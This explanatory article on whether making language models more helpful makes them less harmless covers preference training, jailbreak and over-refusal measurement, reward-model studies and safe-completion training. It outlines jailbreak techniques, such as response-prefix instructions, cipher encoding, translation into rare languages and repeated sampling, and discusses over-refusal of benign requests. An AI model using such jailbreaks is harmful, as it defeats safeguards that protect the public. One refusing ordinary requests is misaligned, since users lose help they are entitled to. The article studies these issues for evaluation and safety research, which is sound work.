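# When making a language model more helpful makes it less harmless

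## What helpfulness and harmlessness mean and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models further to work as assistants that answer questions, draft documents and write code. Much of this further training aims to make the models helpful and harmless. Helpfulness is how well a model does what its user legitimately asks. Harmlessness is how reliably it avoids giving assistance or content that causes harm.

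Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict directly when a user asks for help with something dangerous. Developers often change a model to make it follow instructions better, flatter users less or return its output in a fixed format. These changes can also create a less obvious conflict by altering how readily the model helps with harmful requests.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

The terms "helpful" and "harmless" come from an Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). It gives a working definition of an "aligned" AI system, roughly one that acts as people would want it to, as helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content,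 politely refuses to help with dangerous acts and, ideally, recognises disguised requests for such help.

The same paper says that the criteria are ambiguous and that the best behaviour "will involve a compromise between them". Its definition of helpfulness already contains an exception for harmful tasks, so refusing to explain bomb-making doesn't count as unhelpful. This exception removes some of the conflict by definition, but it leaves open how to train a model to refuse that request while still answering a chemistry student's questions.

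In an appendix, Askell and colleagues sorted conflicts between the criteria by whose interests are at stake. They argued that the conflict is superficial when an unwelcome truth may hurt the same person it helps, because both criteria come down to that person's interests. When someone wants a bomb to use against others, redefining the criteria doesn't remove the conflict, because the assistant has to side with somebody. They also conceded that views of harm vary across people and cultures, and left it to whoever deploys a model to define harm.

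Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then turned two of the three words into data. Crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two replies at each step. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The team trained scoring models on these choices and found that a scorer trained mainly on one goal did much worse than chance on the other. A helpfulness scorer, in other words, did not merely ignore harm. It tended to favour the harmful reply. (Scorers trained on a mixture of the data could handle both.)

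### How developers put preferences into a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's GPT-3, a model that simply predicted text, was turned into the assistant InstructGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

**Supervised fine-tuning** is further training on example prompts and replies. Contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This makes replies like the examples more probable, but it doesn't directly show the model which of two other replies would be worse. Customers and outside researchers also fine-tune models on their own data, which is called benign fine-tuning when the data contains nothing harmful.

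**A reward model** is a separate model that learns from human preferences to score replies. Contractors ranked alternative replies to the same prompt, with about 33,000 prompts in the dataset. The usual formula for turning scores into predicted preferences, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

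Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. The assistant has not changed at this stage.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) puts the scores to use. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

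The second term keeps the assistant close to the model it started from, and β sets how strongly. Without this term, Rafailov and colleagues explain, the assistant could drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse into a few high-scoring answers. RLHF makes high-scoring replies more likely, including replies that no contractor demonstrated.

**Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the best model gives each reply its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), up to a constant for each prompt. Turn that equation around and the score becomes

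β × log(new probability of the reply / old probability of the reply)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The term cancels when two replies to one prompt are compared, so the preference formula above can train the assistant directly. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with most force on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

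None of these procedures contains a term for harm. A model learns to refuse because the training examples include refusals or because raters preferred them. Bai and colleagues pointed out that InstructGPT was not trained for harmlessness as a separate goal. Every procedure except reward modelling adjusts the same weights that produce refusals, so new examples aimed at another behaviour may also change the refusals.

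### Counting harmful replies and needless refusals

Researchers measure helpfulness in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues used a win rate, and found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. Askell and colleagues converted such win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead in Elo means winning about 64% of comparisons. Other researchers rely on tests with known answers.

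A test of harmlessness starts from a list of requests that a model ought not to fulfil. The tester may send them plainly or as jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a jailbreak as a transformation of the plain request, such as adding an instruction at the end to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or rewriting the request in a computer encoding. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, sent either way, that the model complies with.

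Some developers report the share of responses that are harmless rather than the share that are harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model's reply did not assist the harm. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic runs them with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages, because those instructions can change the result.

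A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both measures, so testers also need the over-refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests that a model refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question whose wording resembles a violent one. Two public prompt sets test for over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are benign (*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, 2026). To compute the rate, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a second model to label each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal.

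Suppose a tester sends an invented model 100 harmful requests, then the same 100 disguised as jailbreaks, then 100 acceptable requests.

| Prompts | Model helps | Model refuses or safely redirects | Resulting rate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 100 harmful, asked plainly | 12 | 88 | Attack success rate 12%; harmless response rate 88% |
| The same 100, as jailbreaks | 30 | 70 | Attack success rate 30%; harmless response rate 70% |
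| 100 acceptable | 85 | 15 | Over-refusal rate 15% |

The two harm rates add up to 100% here because a single judge put one reply to each request into one of two categories. Real tests are less clear-cut, and the result can depend more on the judge than on the model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated each request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when another language model rated whether the reply was specific and convincing. Of one model's 50 final replies, 31 just translated the request back into English, which explains much of the gap.

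Phrase-matching can also mistake a partly compliant reply for a refusal. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. A word search would probably count that as a refusal, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such replies for their procedural detail. Phrase-matching works better on older models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical, while newer models vary their wording and give reasons. Some replies don't fit a yes-or-no count, and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale that runs from a direct answer through partial help to a refusal that also shuts down safe related questions.

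Measured harmlessness also depends on how many times each request is tried. If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2, an older open-weight model. According to their model judge, it gave no successful replies when each of 50 plain requests was sent once. When each was sent 100 times, it gave at least one successful reply to half of them, though some of the replies in the experiment were incoherent or off topic.

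Chouldechova and colleagues liken a careless comparison of attack success rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other. They also show that using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison. In their example, two systems each comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same problem could mislead a developer comparing an old version of a model with a new one, because a new style of refusal could look like a change in safety.

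The list of requests also needs checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of "harmful" prompts that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The set also had ten prompts on political activities, and they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy for only one of them. A high attack success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

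### How a loss stays silent

A silent trade-off occurs when a model becomes more helpful but less harmless, and either nobody measures the loss of harmlessness or nobody reports it where users would see it. Suppose the developer of the invented model retrains it to refuse less readily, and its over-refusal rate falls from 15% to 5%. Users notice the improvement at once, but three things can keep them from noticing any loss of harmlessness.

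The simplest reason a loss of harmlessness goes unnoticed is that nobody reruns the harm test. The developer wanted to reduce needless refusals, so they measured only those before releasing the new version. The 30% attack success rate for jailbreaks was measured on the old version, which users no longer have. Developers can easily make this mistake in good faith, particularly when the change, such as a new output format, seems unrelated to safety.

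An average can also hide a category that got worse. In this case, the developer does rerun the plain harmful requests and splits the results by subject.

| Prompts | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraud and hacking: helped with, of 60 | 9 | 3 |
| Weapons: helped with, of 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-harm: helped with, of 10 | 1 | 6 |
| **All harmful requests: helped with, of 100** | **12** | **11** |
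| Harmless response rate | 88% | 89% |
| Over-refusal rate | 15% | 5% |

Both overall rates improved, but the harmless response rate on self-harm prompts fell from 90% to 40%. Each category affects the average in proportion to its share of the prompts. Self-harm makes up a tenth of the list, so a 50-point fall there lowers the average by five points. Fraud and hacking make up six tenths, so a ten-point gain there raises it by six. With 16 policy areas of equal size, one area could get worse by 16 points and lower the overall rate by only one. Someone could also blame the fall on chance because there were only ten self-harm prompts, which is a reason to test more of them before release.

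The remaining way is to report the loss under a reassuring summary. The developer has the second table but writes "safety is in line with the previous version" on the first page and puts the self-harm row deep in an appendix. A reader who stops before the appendix won't learn of the loss. In its June 2026 summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the models "perform similarly to our previous models" on sensitive requests and then, a sentence or so later, reported regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic did disclose the regressions, but anyone who quoted only the opening line would make the results sound better than they were.

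Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depend on internal testing frameworks or on configurations that the public cannot use, which it described as common in the industry. Anthropic notes that earlier models' scores change between system cards as it updates its tests, so it is safer to compare models within the same table than across cards.

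### The alignment tax is a different loss

The "alignment tax" is capability lost to safety or alignment training, which is easy to confuse with harmlessness lost to helpfulness training. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They greatly reduced the loss by mixing in updates on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the general test score before safety training minus the score after it. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures only the loss in reasoning, which it calls the "safety tax", and counts no tax if the reasoning score holds steady or rises.

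The tax varies in size and can be negative. Bai and colleagues found that small models did worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF, while their two largest models did better on tasks posed without worked examples. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming an unavoidable loss.

The opposite trade-off, in which a developer pursues helpfulness and the model becomes less harmless, can go unnoticed. The alignment-tax formula doesn't include harmful requests, so a developer could compute it correctly for every release and never learn about the result in the self-harm row. The formula can also miss over-refusal. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process may still get full marks on a coding test that contains no violent-sounding requests.

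## The view that more helpfulness costs harmlessness

Some researchers think developers should expect to lose some harmlessness whenever they make a model more helpful. Answering a harmful request takes much the same behaviour as answering an innocent one, so training a model to comply more in general will also make it comply more with requests it ought to refuse. The weaker form of this view is that the loss happens by default and developers have to work to prevent it, while the stronger form is that some of the loss remains whatever they do. There is good evidence for the weaker form, but the stronger form is clearly right only about requests whose harm depends on who sends them.

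### Preferences that pull in opposite directions

The experimental case starts with Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 knew of no earlier work that had studied this tension directly. They trained a series of reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, changing only the mixture, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Only the models trained entirely on one goal scored worse than chance on the other. Between these extremes, the exact proportions mattered less for larger models.

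In another experiment they changed how heavily training counted mistakes about harm:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters (the numbers that training sets), but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggested that a reward model first classifies the request by type and then scores the reply accordingly, and that larger models are better at classifying requests.

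The worse-than-chance results on harmlessness may partly reflect how the data was collected. Crowdworkers wrote the harmlessness conversations to provoke bad behaviour, so the more cooperative reply would often have been the more harmful one. The opposite failure is harder to explain this way. Reward models trained only on harmlessness tended to prefer the less helpful reply to ordinary requests, where there was usually nothing harmful to avoid. They had apparently learned to favour withholding help in general.

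Some pairs of goals don't interfere like this. When the same team mixed their data with comparisons of article summaries, large reward models trained on the mix did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

The tension also appeared in the assistants' behavior. Early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because refusal is easy to learn, since "I can't answer that" scores well on almost any harmful request. Their workers had also picked the more harmful of two replies, so the assistants could learn from the data what to avoid but not what a very good answer to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. An assistant trained only for helpfulness was far easier to provoke into harmful replies, while one trained for both was very helpful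 and much less harmful. This supports the weaker form of the view but fits poorly with the stronger one.

### One network that must both comply and refuse

*Jailbroken* (2023) attributes some jailbreaks to "competing objectives". Developers train one network towards several goals, and a user can write a prompt that makes those goals conflict. For example, the prompt might include a harmless-looking instruction about how the reply should begin. The model tends to obey because training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions, and it is then less likely to refuse the rest of the request. The paper attributes other jailbreaks to safety training that covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. Those failures don't require conflicting goals, so a successful jailbreak isn't necessarily evidence for this view.

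Sometimes the replies themselves show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a US senator's home address. A reply that supplied an address scored 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while a refusal scored −0.46 and 15.13. No reply can both reveal the address and keep it private. In another example, a user wants to improve a phishing website. Compared with a bare refusal, a reply that declined but offered legitimate guidance lost a little harmlessness and gained far more helpfulness. The loss is consistent with a strict trade-off, although such a small difference between two automatic scores may not mean much.

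Better training could teach a model to handle the phishing request well, but it can't solve cases where the harm depends on who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, and so may someone trying to make a virus evade immunity. Suppose 1,000 people send this question in identical words and ten of them mean harm. A model that answers with probability p helps, on average, 990p legitimate users and 10p dangerous ones. Raising p increases both numbers, and training can't change their ratio because the model receives the same text every time.

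Wybitul proposes checking users' identities or professional certificates before releasing the most sensitive answers. The conflict is therefore permanent only for a system that has no information about users beyond the conversation. The conflict may also affect only a small part of ordinary use. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries.

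### Reward models trained on one goal or both

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used the preference data that Bai and colleagues had published to look for the conflict inside reward models. They trained three kinds of reward model from each of six small open models in the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families: one on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. With three runs of each, this produced 54 reward models. They tested these on 25 tasks, 17 about helpfulness and eight about harmlessness, in which a reward model has to give the best reply the highest score. Two of the harmlessness tasks used prompts that sound alarming but are innocent and should be answered.

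Models trained on both goals did almost as well on the helpfulness tasks as models trained only on helpfulness, averaging 50.3% against 51.3%. On the harmlessness tasks they averaged about 61%, roughly ten points below the harmlessness-only models, even though their training data included all the same harmlessness comparisons. Adding helpfulness data made the models worse at judging harm, as the view predicts. But the published data contain more helpfulness comparisons than harmlessness ones, and a more even mixture might have split the drop in performance differently between the two goals.

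The gap seems to disappear in the largest SmolLM2 model (1.7 billion parameters), where the mixed version scored 72.1% on the harmlessness tasks and the harmlessness-only version scored 72.5%. However, the harmlessness-only models failed almost completely on the two tasks that reward answering, which lowered their average. Separating those two tasks from the other six changes the comparison.

| Reward model | Six other harmlessness tasks | Two tasks that reward answering | All eight |
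|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 135 million parameters, harmlessness only | 88.0% | 13.1% | 69.3% |
| 135 million parameters, mixed | 47.0% | 61.9% | 50.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, harmlessness only | 94.6% | 6.3% | 72.5% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, mixed | 74.0% | 66.4% | 72.1% |

On the six other tasks, the larger mixed model was still 20 points behind. This was half the smaller mixed model's gap, so size reduced the conflict but did not remove it. The GPT-2 models did not improve steadily with size.

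Tanwar and Atanasova also took the cases that at least one single-goal model had judged correctly and counted how many the mixed model also judged correctly. The share was 62% on the harmlessness tasks and 57% on the helpfulness tasks. It was 87% on refusing offensive requests, but only about 25% on several tests with a deliberately misleading wrong answer. These figures probably overstate the interference, because when two single-goal models disagree about a pair of replies, one of them has to be right. The mixed model would therefore have to judge nearly every pair correctly to reach 100%.

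One finding counts against this view. In one set of reply pairs from LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, the wrong reply answers a closely related instruction instead of the one given. The harmlessness-only models chose the right reply 74% of the time and the helpfulness-only models 23%, far below the 50% expected by chance. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model less likely to prefer replies that only look helpful. If so, a developer could sometimes improve helpfulness by training for harmlessness.

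A simpler explanation is that the harmlessness-only models may favor the less impressive reply, which is the right choice only when the more impressive one is worse. On an easy test that compares replies from GPT-4 Turbo with those of Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, they picked the better reply just 18% of the time.

To find where the conflict arises, the researchers identified the 10% of neurons (individual units of the network) that were most active on each goal's data and switched them off. A model trained only for harmlessness scored about 12 points lower on harmlessness tasks without its harmlessness neurons, and slightly higher on helpfulness tasks. A model trained only for helpfulness scored 7 points lower on helpfulness tasks without its helpfulness neurons, and about 5 points higher on harmlessness tasks.

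The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for sets drawn at random. In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether shared neurons do the same useful job for both goals by copying these neurons' activity from each single-goal model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tasks, the two copies tended to push results in opposite directions, with an average agreement of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the average was −0.04, showing almost no tendency either way.

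This is good evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same parts of a small reward model, at least when the model scores responses for harm. It doesn't show whether an assistant trained with that reward model would be less harmless, or whether much larger networks represent the two goals more separately.

### How hard to push

A more mathematical argument comes from steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. A developer adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it writes. Comparing activations on harmful and harmless text gives a vector for harmlessness, and a coefficient r scales that vector. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens as r grows.

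They define alignment, B, as the probability of an aligned reply minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. If the push cleanly separates aligned answers from misaligned ones, then

B(r) ≥ tanh(kr + arctanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the starting value and k reflects how well the push separates the answers. The tanh curve is nearly straight in the middle and flattens out as it approaches 1. Alignment therefore rises roughly in proportion to a small push, unless the model starts out almost completely misaligned.

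Helpfulness, P, is the probability of correctly answering a question that has nothing to do with the behaviour being steered. Leaving out two constants that make the limit looser, the result is

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + cr²)]

where P₀ is the starting probability and c reflects how much noise the push adds. The square comes from assuming that the push is random with respect to the unrelated question, so it raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers others. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which makes the rises count for slightly more than the falls. Take two equally likely wrong answers, and raise one score by 0.1 while lowering the other by 0.1. Their combined weight grows by only 0.5%. With shifts of 1 instead of 0.1, it grows by 54%.

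The table is for a model that starts with B₀ = 0 and P₀ = 80%. It uses k = 1 and c = 0.08, which are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their experiments.

| Size of push, r | Lowest possible alignment | Highest possible helpfulness |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.00 | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 79.7% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 78.7% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 75.2% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 63.7% |

The first small push improves alignment a lot and lowers helpfulness by a fraction of a point. Increasing the push from 2 to 4 adds almost no alignment and lowers helpfulness by more than 11 points. The formulas don't prove that small pushes do little harm to helpfulness, because they give only an upper limit on helpfulness, which could fall faster than that limit. The evidence comes from experiments, mainly with two versions of Llama 2 13B. A push of 2.5 was enough to reverse the models' typical behaviour, and the probability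 they gave to correct answers on law, genetics and computer science questions fell only moderately.

Wolf and colleagues steered models mostly on harm and bias and measured the damage to general ability, which is closer to the alignment tax than to a loss of harmlessness. Their reasoning can also be applied in reverse, to how steering for helpfulness affects harmlessness. If steering towards tidier formatting affects refusals only as random noise, a small amount should reduce harmlessness very little. Steering towards compliance works directly against refusal, so harmlessness should fall in proportion from the start. In practice, even formatting may be related to refusal. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering towards either compliance or JSON, a structured data format, made models more likely to help with harmful requests.

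Ordinary training may disturb a model less than steering does. Wolf and colleagues show that one step of preference training is equivalent to a small steering push, but training takes many such steps and can adjust several behaviours, so the noise needn't build up. *SafeSteer* (2026) partly supports this. Adding a refusal vector to Llama models greatly shifted their activations on 300 general prompts, while models that learned safe behaviour from the steered versions showed almost no shift. However, the comparison reduced the activations to two dimensions, so it could have missed changes in other dimensions.

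### Where the view parts from its rivals

Both sides can accept that careless training for helpfulness weakens refusals, as experiments with benign fine-tuning have found, but they disagree about careful training. If the stronger form of the view is right, a developer who already uses the best available method can reduce over-refusal only by accepting more harmful replies. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) found a pattern like this among existing methods, where those designed for the most harmlessness typically lost a lot of helpfulness, though a better method might avoid this trade-off.

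*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) takes an equally strong position on the alignment tax, which it defines as general performance that safety training will "inevitably sacrifice". This definition assumes that the loss always occurs, but the two largest models that Bai and colleagues trained are counterexamples, since they improved on many general tests.

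People who trust in better training deny that developers have to trade harmlessness for helpfulness. According to *SAVeR²*, safety training harms reasoning only when its update to the model points against the update that would improve reasoning. The method removes the opposing part of the safety update, but when the conflict is severe, little of that update may remain. Developers might also be able to protect refusals separately, since some studies reviewed in *EvalSafetyGap* trace refusals to particular components in certain models. The shared neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova found would make that harder. People who would judge a model like a drug can accept that the trade-off exists, but they deny that a loss of harmlessness is enough reason to reject a release.

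Unmistakably harmful requests would be the clearest test. If the stronger form of the view is right, a model will comply with more of them as its over-refusal rate falls, even after the best training available. Critics of the view expect the tradeoff to persist only for questions like the one about viral proteins, where it's impossible to tell from the text who is asking or why.

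## The view that better training can raise both

Other researchers blame the conflict on crude training. A model that has learned to refuse whatever sounds dangerous will turn away innocent users, and it will also help people who word a harmful request carefully. If its refusals depended on what the request meant and what someone could do with the answer, it could make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The best evidence for this view is a controlled experiment by OpenAI, in which a new training method made a model more helpful and left it almost as harmless as before. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, are more mixed. Astra resists jailbreaks far better than its predecessor, but it also refuses harmless questions about biology slightly more often.

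### Refusing by surface cues

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same calculations about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the prompt began "Tell me how to light". At least one response must have been a mistake, because both prompts asked for the same information.

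The trade-off can seem unavoidable when a model relies on poor cues. Suppose a model refuses every request that contains an alarming word, and such words appear in 70 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 innocent ones. It then answers 30% of harmful requests (its attack success rate) and refuses 20% of innocent ones (its over-refusal rate). If the developer trains it to ignore the words half the time, over-refusal falls to 10%, but attack success rises to 65%. A model that judged 95% of each group correctly would have a rate of 5% on both measures.

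OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why models relied on poor cues. They had to answer immediately, without first reasoning through difficult cases, and they had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. Developers wrote a safety policy and used it to label the examples, but did not show it to the models.

A model sometimes has to follow the whole conversation, not just read one message carefully, to judge a request. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a user who asks for a post promoting military aggression, is refused, and then asks for one encouraging people to build a strong national defence. The second request is harmless by itself but suspicious after the first.

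Researchers have proposed several remedies. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when only irrelevant wording changes, and constrained optimisation maximises helpfulness under a fixed limit on harm. OpenAI used two other remedies in the models it sells.

### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 with its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought (their working) before they answer. The method teaches the model the policy itself:

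1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of the policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A reward model that can also read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the bad ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. The model therefore learns to recall the policy and reason about it without having it in front of it.
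5. Reinforcement learning improves this reasoning further, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked how to take payments on a pornographic website without the police being able to trace them. The request was written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, so a word filter would not have flagged it, and the user told the model not to print the decoded message. The o1 model decoded the request in its chain of thought, identified the trick, compared the request with the policy and refused.

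OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreaks from a test called StrongREJECT and on the innocent prompts in XSTest. It reported a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on at least one goal without a loss on the other. But o1 differed from these models in its general reasoning ability too, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the policy training. XSTest is also small, and many of its prompts are harmless but sound alarming. Reasoning should help most easily with prompts of that kind.

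### Rewarding the best reply within policy

Deliberative alignment still taught the model to choose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, gives it more options. During supervised fine-tuning the model learns to answer harmless requests directly, to give general guidance when only the details are dangerous, and otherwise to decline with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

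r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply that fully complies with the policy has s = 1 and a severe violation has s = 0. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal well and offering something useful instead. The scores below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Reply to a risky request | h | s | Reward |
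|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General guidance without dangerous detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A bare refusal scores close to zero, so training encourages the model to find something it can safely say. The last row shows a weakness in multiplying the scores. A reply that mildly violates policy can outscore a compliant one if it is helpful enough, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to policy.

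A model that can give partial answers can be as helpful as one that only answers fully or refuses, while doing less harm, even when it can't tell who is asking. For example, a general overview in reply to Wybitul's question about viral proteins might give a researcher 60% of the value of a full answer but give an attacker only 10%. A model that could only answer fully or refuse would have to answer 60% of the time to be equally useful to researchers, and it would then give attackers 60% of the value too. The advantage depends on the two groups needing different levels of detail, because a partial answer helps neither if the researcher needs exactly the step that the attacker needs.

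OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, which had been based on what the user seemed to be asking for. The new policy is based on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now describe common car-theft methods in broad terms. But it should still refuse a user who says they intend to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

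Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and differed only in the type of safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many ways. The team took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, collected four replies to each from every model, and had a reasoning model grade them.

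In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) safer and slightly more helpful. On malicious prompts, safety stayed about the same overall, and helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was nine percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and ten points higher on malicious ones.

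The unsafe replies also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

OpenAI's graders scored helpfulness only for replies they had judged safe, which could partly explain why the safe-completion model looked more helpful. When a refusal-trained model gives a full but dangerous answer, its helpfulness average excludes that answer but still includes its bare refusals. The graders also judged safety against OpenAI's own policy, which the safe-completion model had learned.

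A separate human evaluation answers much of this objection. Three to five outside reviewers compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing the policy or knowing which model wrote each reply. They judged helpfulness for every pair, including those with unsafe replies.

| Human judgement | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
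|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that making a model more helpful always makes it less harmless. However, reviewers without specialist knowledge might overlook a dangerous detail in a technical answer. The automatic grading also showed a small loss of safety in the controlled pair on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and think the additional failures were probably minor. Still, the two views differ most on unmistakably harmful requests like these, and more than half of the test prompts concerned illegal activity.

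### Whether a good refusal counts as help

Some of the gain in helpfulness depends on what counts as help. One argument that better training can raise both helpfulness and harmlessness is that harmlessness is part of helpfulness, because an assistant that harms its user hasn't helped. Indirect helpfulness builds this idea into the reward. Huang and colleagues also think developers can improve both together, but they would let the priority vary with the setting, putting harmlessness first in education and helpfulness first in creative work.

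The argument works well when someone asks about methods of self-harm and gets support instead, but badly when a fraudster asks for help, because the fraudster's interests conflict with the victim's. Askell and colleagues pointed out that redefining the goals can't remove that conflict.

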